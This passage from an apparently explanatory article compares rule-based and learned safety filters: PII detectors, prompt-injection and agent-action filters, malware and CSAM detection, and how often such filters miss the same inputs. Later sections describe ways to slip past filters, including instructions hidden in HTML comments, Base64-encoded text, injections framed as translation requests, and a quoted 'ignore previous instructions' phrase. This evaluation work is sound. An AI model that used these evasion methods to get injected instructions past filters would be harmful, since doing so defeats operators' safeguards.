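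Rules are better suited to CodeShield's task than to detecting prompt injection, because programming languages have a strict grammar. Some of CodeShield's rules match the structure of the code instead of its exact characters. Whatever the variables are called, such a rule can detect code that puts user input directly into a database query, the mistake that makes SQL injection possible.

Even so, with a recall of 79%, CodeShield missed about one in five insecure pieces of code in Meta's test. Its false alarms do relatively little harm, because LlamaFirewall holds back flagged code until the agent has fixed it. After a wrong flag, the agent usually just has to try again, and the user still gets a program.

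## Detecting personal data with patterns and entity recognition

People often paste personal data into AI services, and it isn't always their own. A support worker might paste in a complaint that contains a customer's card number, or a recruiter might paste in a CV. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model's provider then receives the data and further copies can end up in logs and monitoring tools. A company can prevent this by replacing the personal data before it sends the text to the model.

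Written patterns can find card numbers and email addresses but not names, because the letters in "Greta Fontaine" could just as well name a shop as a person. Most detectors therefore combine patterns with *named entity recognition* (NER), a learned method that labels spans of text as names, places and other types. Much of the early work was in medicine, where hospitals have to remove patients' identities from records before sharing them. In i2b2, a 2014 competition on clinical records, systems that combined rules with statistical models often ranked near the top, according to Yashwant and colleagues.

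### One message through Presidio

Presidio is an open-source hybrid detector from Microsoft. The software consultancy Thoughtworks (2025) has used it in companies that connect their data to language models, but warns that it can miss or misidentify personal data. A company can run Presidio on its own computers. *SurrogateShield* (2026) points out that cloud detection services require the company to send its text to a third party, which is the exposure the company wanted to avoid.

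Presidio consists of *recognisers*, each of which looks for particular types of personal data using rules, a learned model or both. Suppose a customer sends this message:

> Priya Raman here. Please charge 5555 5555 5555 4444 and send the receipt to priya.raman@example.com. My licence number is 482915306. Order 7304 1182 6650 9917 never arrived.

Regular expressions find the email address and the nine-digit licence number. A pattern for card numbers matches any four groups of four digits, so it finds both the card number and the order number.

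A program can tell many such numbers apart with a *checksum*. The Luhn algorithm determines the last digit of a card number from the others. To test a number, the program doubles every second digit from the right, subtracting 9 from any result above 9. It then adds up all the digits, and the number passes if the total is a multiple of 10.

| | Card number | Order number |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled digits | 1+1+1+1+1+1+8+8 = 22 | 5+0+2+7+3+1+9+2 = 29 |
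| Other digits | 5+5+5+5+5+5+4+4 = 38 | 3+4+1+2+6+0+9+7 = 32 |
| Total | 60 | 61 |
| Result | Passes | Fails |

A random 16-digit number passes one time in ten, because for any first 15 digits exactly one final digit brings the total to a multiple of 10. If the order number had ended in 6, the detector would have treated it as a card number. Out of a million random 16-digit order numbers, about 100,000 would pass.

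Changing any single digit of a valid card number makes it fail the checksum, so a detector that requires a valid checksum will miss a card number with one mistyped digit. The miss matters even though nobody can pay with the mistyped number, because only 16 valid numbers differ from it by one digit, and one of them is the real card number.

To find the customer's name, Presidio uses a learned model, by default one from the open-source language library spaCy. The model labels "Priya Raman" as a person based on the words and the surrounding text.

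Each detection has a score, which *Hardening x402* (Stantchev, 2026) explains is a heuristic weight and not a probability, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of such detections are right. A successful checksum raises the score, and nearby *context words* can raise it too. Context words matter for the licence number because, as Microsoft acknowledges, any nine-digit number could be a driver's licence number. Suppose the pattern alone scores 0.3, the word "licence" adds 0.35, and the threshold is 0.5. The number in the message then scores 0.65 and the detector flags it. The same digits after the word "batch" would score 0.3 and stay in the text.

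Detections can overlap or split a name into parts. A recogniser for web addresses might flag "example.com" inside the email address, and the learned model might find "Priya" and "Raman" separately. Microsoft's code sorts the detections by position, resolves overlaps and joins neighbouring detections of the same type if only a space separates them. Presidio merges overlapping detections of the same type by default, according to documentation published by Tessl. When the types differ, Yashwant and colleagues' system keeps the detection that starts first and skips any that overlap it, so it would keep the whole email address and ignore the web address inside it.

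Finally, the software replaces each detection with a placeholder:

> [PERSON_1] here. Please charge [CARD_1] and send the receipt to [EMAIL_1]. My licence number is [LICENCE_1]. Order 7304 1182 6650 9917 never arrived.

The company can keep a table of the original values and put them back into the model's reply.

### Placeholders and invented values

Numbered placeholders let a model distinguish the people in a text, which a single "[REDACTED]" label would not. But Yashwant and colleagues' system reuses a placeholder only when the name matches exactly. "Andre Kowalczyk" becomes PERSON_1 wherever it appears, while "Andre" alone becomes PERSON_2, so the model may treat one person as two.

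Placeholders also make text less useful for training other models. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (Sadani and Kumar, 2026) trained an NER model on 400 documents and tested it on 100 unaltered ones. The model's F1 was 96.0% with the original training documents and 65.6% with random invented values in place of the personal data. With placeholders, F1 fell to zero because the model had never seen a real name or address in training.

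In another of their tests, 24.9% of the true values remained in the text whether detected values were replaced with invented ones or placeholders, because the same detector had missed them. That count doesn't reflect that a missed name is harder for a reader to spot among realistic fakes than among placeholders.

### Messy text

Tests on clean documents overstate how well detectors work on the text people type. In *Mind the Gap*, Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026) built a test from 560 messy examples with synthetic personal data, including run-on sentences, abbreviations, typing errors and mixed languages. They compared spaCy's NER alone, Presidio with the same spaCy model, and Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model prompted with a description of the data to find. The table gives recall for each type of data.

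| Type of data | spaCy | Presidio | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Social Security numbers | – | 100% | 92.2% |
| IP addresses | – | 100% | 86.3% |
| Card numbers | – | 70.0% | 54.3% |
| Phone numbers | – | 76.3% | 100% |
| Email addresses | – | 95.2% | 93.8% |
| Names | 95.1% | 95.1% | 77.7% |
| Locations | 45.7% | 45.7% | 47.1% |

Presidio's patterns found every Social Security number because they aren't affected by missing punctuation or bad grammar elsewhere in a message. They did worse when the data itself had an unusual form, such as a card number with odd spacing or a phone number with an extension. Presidio also found every date of birth, but only 49.2% of its flags for that type were correct, because it treated numbers such as 6574 as dates.

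Qwen had the highest F1 on examples with typing errors, at 86.9%, compared with 65.9% for Presidio and 52.2% for spaCy, although each score covers only the types of personal data that the detector supports. Zafar and Nowaczyk suggest that Qwen's training data contained many misspellings. However, Qwen's output was unreadable for 14 of the 560 examples, and a service that treated those outputs as "nothing found" would pass on the whole text unchanged.

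All three detectors found fewer than half of the locations. Presidio gets its locations from spaCy, so this result reflects only two models. The software that generated the test data invented city names such as "Salaston", which probably made the task harder than usual. But on clean examples from the same generator, recall was 72.5% for spaCy and 93.8% for Qwen, so the invented names can't be the only cause.

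Qwen often labelled a card number as a Social Security number, or included the city in a longer street address. The test counted these as misses, but a company that masks every detection would still have removed the data. Zafar and Nowaczyk are therefore wrong to treat Qwen's overall miss rate of 21.3% as the share of personal data that would leak. The test was too lenient about partial matches, however, because it counted any overlap as a success. A detector that flagged only "Priya" in "Priya Raman" would pass, even though "Raman" would remain in the text.

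Zafar and Nowaczyk recommend running all three kinds of detector in parallel, so that data leaks only if all three miss it. They didn't test this combination, which would also produce the false alarms of all three. Qwen2.5-3B is far weaker than current language models, so its results are weak evidence of what a larger model would find.

### Names outside sentences

NER relies heavily on grammar and capital letters, and some text lacks both. Stantchev studied x402, a protocol that lets AI agents pay for online services. Each payment request includes a web address and short descriptions, which can contain personal data. In 2,000 synthetic requests, patterns alone found all the email addresses, card numbers, bank account numbers and Social Security numbers, but none of the names. Adding spaCy's NER raised recall on names to 55.1% and overall recall from 62.5% to 83.4%.

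The model usually recognised a full name in a sentence, but not in a web address such as "/records/john-smith/summary", where the name has no capitals and no sentence around it. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.3 barely changed the results, because a name the model never detects has no score to compare with the threshold. Stantchev suggests splitting web addresses at hyphens and other separators before running NER, but didn't test this.

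Informal chat causes similar misses. Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*, found 159 messages with names that a tutoring company's Presidio system had missed. In their made-up examples, Presidio finds the name in "hey Olivia" but not in "hey olivia".

### Numbers mistaken for identifiers

The tutoring company's larger problem was false alarms. Its system combined Presidio with added rules, and 65% of the messages it altered contained a wrong redaction. In one, it apparently removed part of the answer to 9351 ÷ 7 as a driver's licence number. Transcripts that lack the numbers are of little use to researchers studying how pupils learn mathematics.

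Zhou and colleagues turned 1,000 of the company's tutoring sessions into a test set called MathEd-PII. These are the results for Presidio and for Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the six language models they tested:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 25.4% | 74.7% | 37.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, basic prompt | 88.7% | 76.0% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with mathematical passages marked | 88.8% | 76.4% | 82.1% |

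Telling Gemini about the mathematics made almost no difference, although Zhou and colleagues emphasise the value of doing so. A more general warning about mathematical content lowered Gemini's F1 to 79.6%. Nearly all of the improvement over Presidio came from using a capable language model, which could recognise from the conversation that a number was part of a calculation.

Much of Presidio's poor result came from dates, which accounted for 3,386 of its roughly 4,360 false alarms, although the sessions contained only a handful of real dates. Switching off date detection would have raised its precision to about 60% and its F1 to about 67%, though it would have missed those few dates. An operator could discover this problem by reading a small sample of the flags. Zhou and colleagues attribute the false dates to rules, but Presidio can also take dates from spaCy's model, and the results don't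 separate the two.

The labels may also favour language models. The researchers had only transcripts that the company had already redacted. They used a language model to judge which redactions were correct, look for personal data that the company had missed, and fill the gaps with invented values. They reviewed its work on 100 sessions and improved the prompt before applying it to the rest. Another language model might agree with these labels partly because it tends to make the same judgments.

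### Is it worth adding a learned model?

Patterns are so much faster than NER that a company might consider using them alone. Yashwant and colleagues compared four designs on 100 synthetic CVs. In each case the service already had the name of the CV's owner and removed it with a simple search, so only the names of other people, such as references, required NER.

| Design | Personal data caught | Median time per CV |
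|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | 88.9% | 0.20 ms |
| Presidio, with some added patterns | 100% | 37.59 ms |
| Presidio for names, patterns for the rest | 100% | 30.23 ms |
| spaCy for names, patterns for the rest | 100% | 13.48 ms |

The last design, called the fast hybrid, runs only spaCy's entity recognizer. It added 0.15% to the time of a typical language model call, which took about nine seconds, so speed is a poor reason to leave out NER in front of a language model. Loading time can matter more if a service starts a new process for each request, since Presidio took five seconds to start and the patterns took less than a millisecond.

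The accuracy results are much less informative, because the design of the CVs largely determined them. Each CV had nine scored items, one of which was the name of a reference. The patterns caught only the other eight every time, for an accuracy of 88.9%. If each CV had listed three references with phone numbers, the patterns would have caught 10 of 13 items, or 76.9%.

The data also had very little variety. Every CV had the same layout, and the generator chose from ten first names, ten last names and five names for references, so the 100 references that NER found were the same five names repeated. Yashwant and colleagues say that the 100% result applies only to these CVs and that they expect misses on real text. The difference can be large, as with Stantchev's 55.1% for names in payment requests.

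Even this simple data needed a hand-written exception. The CVs were for warehouse jobs, and spaCy sometimes labelled the "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person, so the researchers made a list of such words and ignored any detected name that contained one. With "jack" on the list, the name of a job reference called Jack Fontaine would stay in the text. Like other allow-rules, this exception can fail without anyone noticing.

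Developers also have to decide what happens when the learned model fails. Yashwant and colleagues recommend falling back on patterns, which would leak some names but still remove card numbers and addresses. Stantchev's software blocks the payment instead, on the grounds that a delayed payment does less harm than a leaked name.

### Other countries and languages

A pattern for US Social Security numbers won't detect India's Aadhaar numbers, and a learned model may not have seen many names from a particular country. *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection* (Rajgarhia, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) proposes RECAP, a system for 13 combinations of language and country. It uses separate patterns for each country's fixed formats and the language model GPT-4o to find names, addresses, usernames and passwords.

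Simply combining the patterns with GPT-4o gave an F1 of 51.1%, lower than the 55.8% GPT-4o achieved by itself. RECAP has patterns for more than 300 types of data, and the same digits often matched several of them. It therefore sends these conflicts to GPT-4o, which chooses a label from the context. This raised F1 to 58.5%.

A further step removes detections that lie inside longer ones. For example, a pattern might flag the 24 in "24 Lincoln Avenue" as an age, but the detection of the whole address takes priority. GPT-4o also checks whether short numbers really are ages or card security codes. Together these steps raised F1 to 65.7%. The patterns helped only once the system could resolve conflicting detections. Compared with GPT-4o alone, the finished system had higher recall (60.5% against 43.7%) and lower precision (72.9% against 79.5%).

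Results ranged from 83.4% for Dutch in Belgium to 56.7% for Arabic in the United Arab Emirates. All the personal data was synthetic. Existing NER models had an average F1 of 36.0% in the test, but they label only broad types such as people and places. Rajgarhia and colleagues acknowledge that these models could not find most of the personal data in the test.

These F1 scores are not comparable with those in *Mind the Gap* either, because RECAP had to find the exact start and end of each item, whereas Zafar and Nowaczyk accepted any overlap.

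### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

A detector can also use a learned model for every type of data, including those with fixed formats. One example is OpenAI's Privacy Filter, released in April 2026, which is small enough to run on a laptop. It labels each token as the beginning, middle or end of an item of personal data, as an item by itself, or as ordinary text (OpenAI, 2026). It distinguishes eight types of data, including names, phone numbers and passwords.

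If the model chose each label separately, it might mark the end of a name without marking its beginning. Viterbi decoding avoids this by finding the highest-scoring valid sequence of labels for the whole text. Users can adjust the scoring to favour recall or precision.

Privacy Filter had an F1 of 96.0% on PII-Masking-300k, a large synthetic test set. OpenAI also gives a corrected F1 of 97.4%, after a language model reviewed apparent false alarms and found about 10,000 that were unlabeled personal data. The correction could only raise the score, because it didn't change the labels on anything the filter had missed.

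OpenAI then tested how much the filter depends on clues. Some examples had a phrase such as "This is my home landline number" before the data, some had it after, and some had only the data. The table shows recall for each case.

| Type of data | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone numbers | 91.9% | 57.4% | 31.8% |
| Dates | 89.4% | 49.6% | 22.0% |
| Addresses | 41.4% | 36.8% | 21.4% |
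| Names | 99.4% | 95.5% | 88.5% |
| Email addresses | 100% | 97.4% | 96.2% |

Some of the filter's misses on phone numbers without a contextual clue are consistent with its purpose. OpenAI trained it to flag the phone numbers of private people, and a bare number could just as well belong to a restaurant. A pattern would flag both, so it is the better choice for a company that wants to remove every phone number, but the filter is better for one that needs to keep public numbers.

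This explanation doesn't cover the examples with a clue after the number. "442 222 47571 is my home landline number" is just as clear as the version with the clue first, and the filter reads text in both directions. Yet it missed over 40% of such phone numbers, possibly because most of its training examples had the clue first. OpenAI also found that recall fell when the clue came much earlier in a conversation than the number.

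Detection rates also varied by language. When a clue came before the data, the filter found 95.6% of the personal data in English, but 74.1% in Bengali and 71.5% in Turkish.

Privacy Filter scored much lower in an outside test than on OpenAI's main benchmark. Sadani and Kumar, who used it as their detector, measured an F1 of 58.7% on 100 synthetic documents that come with the model, including tax forms, invoices and bank statements from several countries. Dates caused 44.5% of the false alarms, and non-English addresses were the largest source of misses. The 24.9% of true values that remained in their text were values the filter had missed.

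A filter can score low partly because a test defines personal data differently. OpenAI tested its filter on SPY, a set of medical and legal questions that counts only information about the person asking. The filter also flagged other people's details, and its F1 was 54.5%. After further training on a tenth of SPY's training examples, its F1 rose to 96.2%. A company whose definition differs from OpenAI's therefore needs labelled examples and another round of training. With Microsoft's Presidio, it can handle simple differences by editing an *allow list* of terms to leave alone and a *deny list* of terms to always flag.

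### When users hide the data on purpose

Unlike the people in these tests, some users of Roblox, an online games platform, try to get past the detector. Roblox blocks personal data in chat by default because people who want to harm other users may try to move them to another app. It relaxes the restriction for adults and for teenagers who have verified each other as trusted contacts, so an account rule determines how strictly the filter applies.

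Roblox explains that an entity detector has nothing to label when someone suggests moving to another app without writing a name, number or address. Roblox instead trained a classifier to judge whether a user is asking for personal data or sharing it. The newer version also detects attempts to direct people to other platforms. Roblox recommends a threshold of 0.10 for that category, compared with 0.55 for sharing personal data and 0.60 for asking for it.

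To find new disguises, Roblox looks at what users write after the filter blocks them. If the next message passes, it may be a successful second attempt, so people label a sample of these messages and Roblox adds them to the training data. Human testers and language models also try to get past the classifier, and Roblox trains it on the messages it missed.

In November 2025, Roblox reported that the classifier caught 98% of the relevant English messages in an internal test, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag around 60 million of the 6.1 billion messages users send on an average day. The rate in use may be quite different, since Roblox doesn't say how closely the mix of messages in its test matches ordinary chat.

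The classifier's F1 in 2025 was 94.3% on more than 47,000 samples of English chat. When Roblox released the second version in 2026, it tested both on a refreshed set of internal data, along with several other models:

| Model | F1, 2025 test | F1, 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Roblox classifier, first version | 94.3% | 63.4% |
| Roblox classifier, second version | – | 90.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 27.7% | 12.9% |
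| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 26.6% | 21.9% |
| Piiranha, an NER model | 13.9% | 21.0% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | – | 21.0% |

The first version's 31-point drop is not clear evidence that users had learned to evade it, because the test sets differ and the other models' scores changed too. Llama Guard 3's F1 fell by more than half, while Piiranha's rose by half. Roblox's users were unlikely to be trying to evade Llama Guard, so at least some of these changes must come from the test data or from how Roblox ran the tests. The 2025 score also covered only English, and Roblox has since expanded its classifier from 17 languages to 189.

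The two versions are also harder to compare because the second received the surrounding conversation, including other people's messages, while the first received only the messages of the user under review. That context can matter a great deal. A username might seem harmless on its own but not after someone has asked, "how can I contact you?" Roblox says the second version is still better without the other messages, but doesn't give that score.

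Privacy Filter's 21.0% is a poor measure of how well it finds personal data, because Roblox's test also counts messages that contain none, such as requests for it. Roblox's first classifier is specialised too, and its F1 was only 45.5% on a public collection of student writing with labelled personal data.

Ordinary detectors catch some personal data that has been deliberately disguised. OpenAI tested Privacy Filter on several kinds of altered formatting, and its recall ranged from 63% to 98%. For one kind, only 27% of its flags were correct, because the disguised text contained many words that looked like names.

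## Whether rules and classifiers miss the same inputs

Personal-data detectors combine patterns with a learned model because each finds types of data that the other tends to miss. When both filters look for the same thing, the benefit of adding the second is harder to predict and can't be worked out from the recall of each filter alone.

Suppose a service tests a rule and a classifier on the same 1,000 harmful inputs. The rule misses 200 and the classifier misses 100. If the misses are independent, the rule misses a fifth of the classifier's 100 misses, so 20 inputs pass both and the joint recall is 98%. But if the rule misses 80 of those 100, the joint recall is only 92%.

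| Result | Independent misses | Overlapping misses |
|---|---|---|
| Both catch it | 720 | 780 |
| Only the rule catches it | 80 | 20 |
| Only the classifier catches it | 180 | 120 |
| Neither catches it | 20 | 80 |

In both columns, the rule's recall is 80% and the classifier's is 90%. Their joint recall could be anything from 90%, if the rule catches none of the inputs the classifier misses, to 100%, if it catches all of them. Where it falls in that range depends on the rule's recall on the inputs the classifier misses, which is 80% in one column and 20% in the other. Measuring this requires running both filters on the same inputs and recording each filter's verdict on every input.

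### The search of LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of links to more than five billion captioned images on the web. Developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Thiel (2023) searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse images on behalf of the Stanford Internet Observatory, in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*.

In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, Thiel said the search began with images that LAION's classifier had rated most likely to be sexual. Thiel sent their links to PhotoDNA, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection checked the matches. Thiel then looked for images similar in content to the confirmed ones and sent those to PhotoDNA too. Thorn's classifier was run on images that PhotoDNA hadn't matched, and the Canadian centre checked its top results. Thiel also compared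 exact hashes in the dataset with NCMEC's list.

In the first part of the dataset that Thiel searched, PhotoDNA matched 27 images, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*. The similarity search produced 2,773 more candidates, of which 1,954 were still online, and PhotoDNA matched 88 of them. The learned first stage of the cascade, not hash matching, had missed these 88 images. The initial selection had left them out, probably because LAION's classifier had given them lower scores, so PhotoDNA had not checked them before.

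The whole search found 3,226 suspected abuse images, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). Some were new images that weren't on any list, so only the classifier could have found them. But Thorn's classifier ran only on images that PhotoDNA hadn't matched, so the results don't show how many of PhotoDNA's matches the classifier would have missed.

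The number of images that every method missed is also unknown. Thiel called the total a significant undercount, partly because the hash lists were incomplete and about 30% of the links no longer worked. LAION (2024) compared the dataset with newer lists and removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008. Some of the other 1,228 may have pointed to suspected images that nobody had confirmed.

### Counting both filters' misses on agent actions

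*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) counted shared misses directly. Four language models and a filter with 174 regular expressions each checked the same proposed agent actions, 560 of which they should have blocked. The table counts an action as missed if the filter allowed it, with or without a warning. Actions the filter sent to a person for review count as caught.

| Pair | Missed by each | Shared misses expected if independent | Actual shared misses |
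|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Claude Haiku | 75 and 59 | 8 | 9 |
| Rules and Claude Opus | 75 and 59 | 8 | 7 |
| Rules and Claude Sonnet | 75 and 95 | 13 | 10 |
| Haiku and Opus | 59 and 59 | 6 | 29 |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 59 and 95 | 10 | 43 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 59 and 95 | 10 | 49 |

The rules shared about as many misses with each language model as chance would produce, while pairs of language models shared more than four times as many. Models from different companies also missed many of the same actions. When Yang counted a referral to a person as a miss, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 missed 55 actions. Haiku also missed 31 of these, while the rules missed only 10.

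These numbers are too small to establish independence. For the rules and Sonnet, the data are compatible with anything from a strong tendency to miss different actions to a slight tendency to miss the same ones. Before running this part of the analysis, Yang set a standard for claiming independence, and no pair met it.

The rules also had an advantage on most of the test, because their developers had tuned them on one of its three collections of actions and added rules after seeing failures in another. On the third, which covered topics such as cloud services and databases, the rules missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions. Each language model caught all but one to three of those 46. The rules and the language models therefore still had few misses in common, but detecting unfamiliar dangerous actions depended mostly on the language models.

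Yang then added a set of rules for cloud services. They caught 17 more actions in the third collection, but all four language models had already caught those actions, so the joint recall didn't change. By contrast, a crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the dangerous actions but stopped two or three that a group of three language models had missed. A filter's own recall is therefore a poor predictor of how much it adds to joint recall.

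Low recall still limits what a rule can add. In *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026), 75 patterns caught 14.1% of prompt injections and a learned detector caught about 96%. The detector would miss about 40 of 1,000 attacks. If the patterns' misses were independent of the detector's, the patterns would catch only about six of those 40.

### More overlap on prompt injections

In a test of prompt-injection filters, a 93-pattern rule engine and a layered system missed more of the same attacks than chance would produce. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) published both systems' verdicts on each of 3,479 attacks in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*. The layered system uses a learned encoder to compare each text with known examples, but it also has its own rules, so this isn't a clean comparison of rules with a classifier.

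| | Layered system caught | Layered system missed |
|---|---|---|
| Rule engine caught | 2,074 | 50 |
| Rule engine missed | 1,223 | 132 |

If the two systems' misses were independent, about 71 attacks would have got past both, but 132 did. Adding the rule engine to the layered system would catch 50 more attacks, but it would also flag 57 more of the 1,521 harmless requests. At the same rates, in the earlier example of a million messages with 100 harmful ones, it would catch one or two more attacks and raise about 37,000 more false alarms.

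The test data make even these counts uncertain. About two-thirds of the texts were inside one of five fixed wrappers, and each wrapper appeared only with attacks or only with harmless text. A rule that checked just the opening words would have caught 73% of the attacks with no false alarms, while the real rule engine caught 61%. "Caught" also includes requests that were referred to a person rather than refused. Without its optional language model, the layered system refused only 51 of the 5,000 requests and referred 3,424 to a person.

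### Malware and leaked passwords

Antivirus products also combine written signatures with learned detectors. Joyce, Zak and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that about 70 antivirus products had all missed at first (*EMBER2024*, 2025). *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports that a learned detector did substantially worse on these files than in the ordinary test, where it caught 94.5% of malware. Files that get past existing products tend to be hard for a new classifier too. But because those products use both methods, the result doesn't separate what the signatures missed from what the learned detectors missed.

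One way to reduce the overlap is to train the classifier on inputs that the rules don't match. In *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) collected about 2,700 public rules that match patterns in program files. The rules caught 24% of the malware in the main collection and 34% in a newer one. The researchers then trained classifiers only on files that the rules did not match.

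At a 1% false alarm rate, the combined systems performed about as well as classifiers trained on all the data, and one did better on newer malware. But the rules alone wrongly flagged about 0.9% of harmless programs. Raising the classifier's threshold can't remove those false alarms, so the rules used up most of the 1% allowance.

Tests of software that looks for leaked passwords and access keys often leave out everything the rules miss. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) reports an F1 of 98.5% for a language model that separates real secrets from harmless strings, but all 3,000 test examples came from strings that regular expressions had already picked out. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) likewise started with a pattern search of chat conversations, then used a small classifier to remove placeholders. The researchers read 209 conversations and found real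 secrets in 111.

### What moderators see and what HateCheck tests

Human reviewers can find some of the misses, but only in content they see. For *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019), Jhaver, Birman and colleagues worked as Reddit moderators for over a year and interviewed 16 moderators about AutoModerator, a program that applies rules written by each community's volunteers. MIT Technology Review's *Reddit's automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019) reports that the program saved moderators time, but people still had to correct its mistakes.

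*ModSandbox* (2023), a later study of AutoModerator, found that moderators couldn't estimate a rule's effect before using it and often revised their rules only after something had gone wrong. This process finds posts that a rule missed and a person noticed, but a post that both overlooked leaves no record. If a community later trained a classifier on its moderators' decisions, that post would count as a harmless example.

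A test designed around specific weaknesses can find misses that ordinary moderation doesn't reveal. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) provides 29 sets of test cases for hate-speech classifiers, based on earlier research and interviews with civil society groups. Separate sets test problems such as negation, altered spelling and posts that quote hateful language to condemn it. Leading classifiers of the time, including two commercial ones, had serious weaknesses that a single F1 score could hide.

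An operator could run a word list on the same cases to see where the word list and the classifier both fail. Both may miss altered spellings, and both may raise false alarms on quotations, because a word list flags a quoted slur and a classifier that relies on trigger words may do the same.

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten languages, which required adapting the spelling cases for Arabic and Mandarin. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) used this kind of test on a general-purpose language model. Much stronger models have replaced those in the original results, but the method still works for comparing a current classifier with a rule.

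### Why the same input gets past both

A shared normalisation step can hide content from both filters. Suppose a service deletes HTML comments from a web page before checking it, because spammers use comments to split words. If an attacker puts an instruction inside a comment, neither filter receives it, but the AI model may read it in the original page. *The Mirror Design Pattern* normalised the text in the same way for all the detectors it compared, so the comparison is fair but can't reveal an error in the normalisation.

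Both filters can also miss encoded text. In Base64, a common way of writing data as plain characters, "ombi" becomes "b21iaQ==". A list that contains "ombi" won't match this string, and a classifier trained on ordinary sentences may not recognise it either. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş's rule engine decodes Base64 before it looks for matches, so the rules may catch text that a classifier can't read. If the service also gives the decoded text to the classifier, both filters may catch it.

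A narrow definition of harm affects both the people who write rules and the people who label examples. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested Meta's Prompt Guard 2 on prompt injections from BIPIA, a public collection. The detector missed only 3 of 30 injections that spread misinformation, but 25 of 30 in the category "Language Translation" and 22 of 30 in "Base Encoding". Injections in these two categories tell the model to translate or encode its answer, which would be a normal request if it came from the user. A rule that looks for "ignore previous instructions" would also miss them, because nothing in their wording is suspicious.

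Some inputs are harder for both filters to recognise. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 harmful inputs in the opening example are hard. The rule misses 160 of these and the classifier misses 80. Of the 800 easy inputs, the rule misses 40 and the classifier misses 20. If the misses are independent within each group, 64 of the hard inputs and one of the easy ones get past both filters. The joint recall is then 93.5%, well below the 98% expected if misses were independent across all inputs, even though neither filter influences the other.

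*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found that difficulty of this kind accounted for 71% of the association between the failures of several jailbreak defences. The researchers had expected the cause to be the language model that all the defences shared, but their results didn't require that explanation. In Yang's test, difficulty accounted for between 32% and 62% of the excess shared misses among language models, depending on how Yang measured it. That range is too wide to show how much of the overlap comes from similarities between the models.

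### When a rule writes the labels

Developers sometimes use a rule to label training examples, a method called *weak supervision*, because it is cheaper than paying people to label them. A classifier trained on these labels can learn to miss the same harmful inputs as the rule, because the rule labeled them harmless.

Suppose 110 messages in the training data contain the phrase "blue festival pills". Sixty are harmful and contain "ombi", 40 are harmful but don't contain it, and 10 are harmless and don't contain it. A rule that matches "ombi" labels the 60 messages containing it harmful and the other 50 harmless.

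| Training data | Share labelled harmful among messages with the phrase but without "ombi" | Likely result for those messages |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from the rule | 0 of 50 | The classifier allows them |
| Labels from careful reviewers | 40 of 50 | The classifier blocks them |

Training on the rule's labels pushes the classifier's score for these 50 messages towards zero, so the classifier misses the same 40 harmful messages as the rule. If the developer also labels the test set with the rule, the classifier appears to have perfect recall.

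Removing the word "ombi" from the training messages while keeping the rule's labels can help. The classifier then has to rely on the phrase, which appears in 60 messages labelled harmful and 50 labelled harmless, so it would score the phrase at about 0.55. With a threshold of 0.5, it would catch the 40 harmful messages that the rule missed and raise 10 false alarms. Weak supervision can therefore produce a classifier that finds more than the rule, but confirming that it has done so requires labels from people or some other independent check.

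EMBER2024 has a similar limitation, although its labels come from many products instead of one rule. Joyce and colleagues labelled a file malicious if at least five unrelated antivirus products detected it, and harmless if none detected it in a repeat scan at least 30 days later. The delay gives the products time to start detecting new malware. But a malicious file that they all still miss is labelled harmless, so a new classifier that correctly flags it appears to be wrong.

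### What would count as complementary

Two filters complement each other in a strong sense if each is better than usual at catching what the other misses. In the opening example, the rule's overall recall is 80%, so it would have to catch more than 80 of the classifier's 100 misses. A rule that catches only 20 of them can still be useful, since it raises recall from 90% for the classifier alone to 92% for the two combined.

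That gain should be compared with the gain from lowering the classifier's threshold, which would also catch some of its misses. Suppose the rule catches 20 misses and adds 500 false alarms, while a lower threshold would catch 30 and add just as many false alarms. The operator should then lower the threshold and leave out the rule. Neither Yang nor Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş made this comparison for adding a rule to a classifier.

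The test items should come from a source that neither filter's developers used, and people should label them without seeing either filter's verdict. Evaluators should also report the results separately for each type of harm. In a mixed test, a pattern for access keys and a jailbreak classifier may share almost no misses simply because they look for different things. That result doesn't show whether a keyword list would catch the jailbreaks that the classifier misses.

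A good classifier misses few harmful inputs, so even a large test set may contain too few misses to estimate precisely what share of them a rule catches. If the classifier misses 10 of 1,000 harmful inputs and the rule catches 8 of those, the rule's true recall on such misses could plausibly be between 44% and 97%. If the rule catches 80 of 100 misses, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%.

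## What it costs an adaptive attacker to evade each kind of filter

Two pairs of filters might each miss 2% of a fixed test set but still differ greatly in how hard an adaptive attacker must work to get an input through and how useful that input still is.

### The cheapest input that passes

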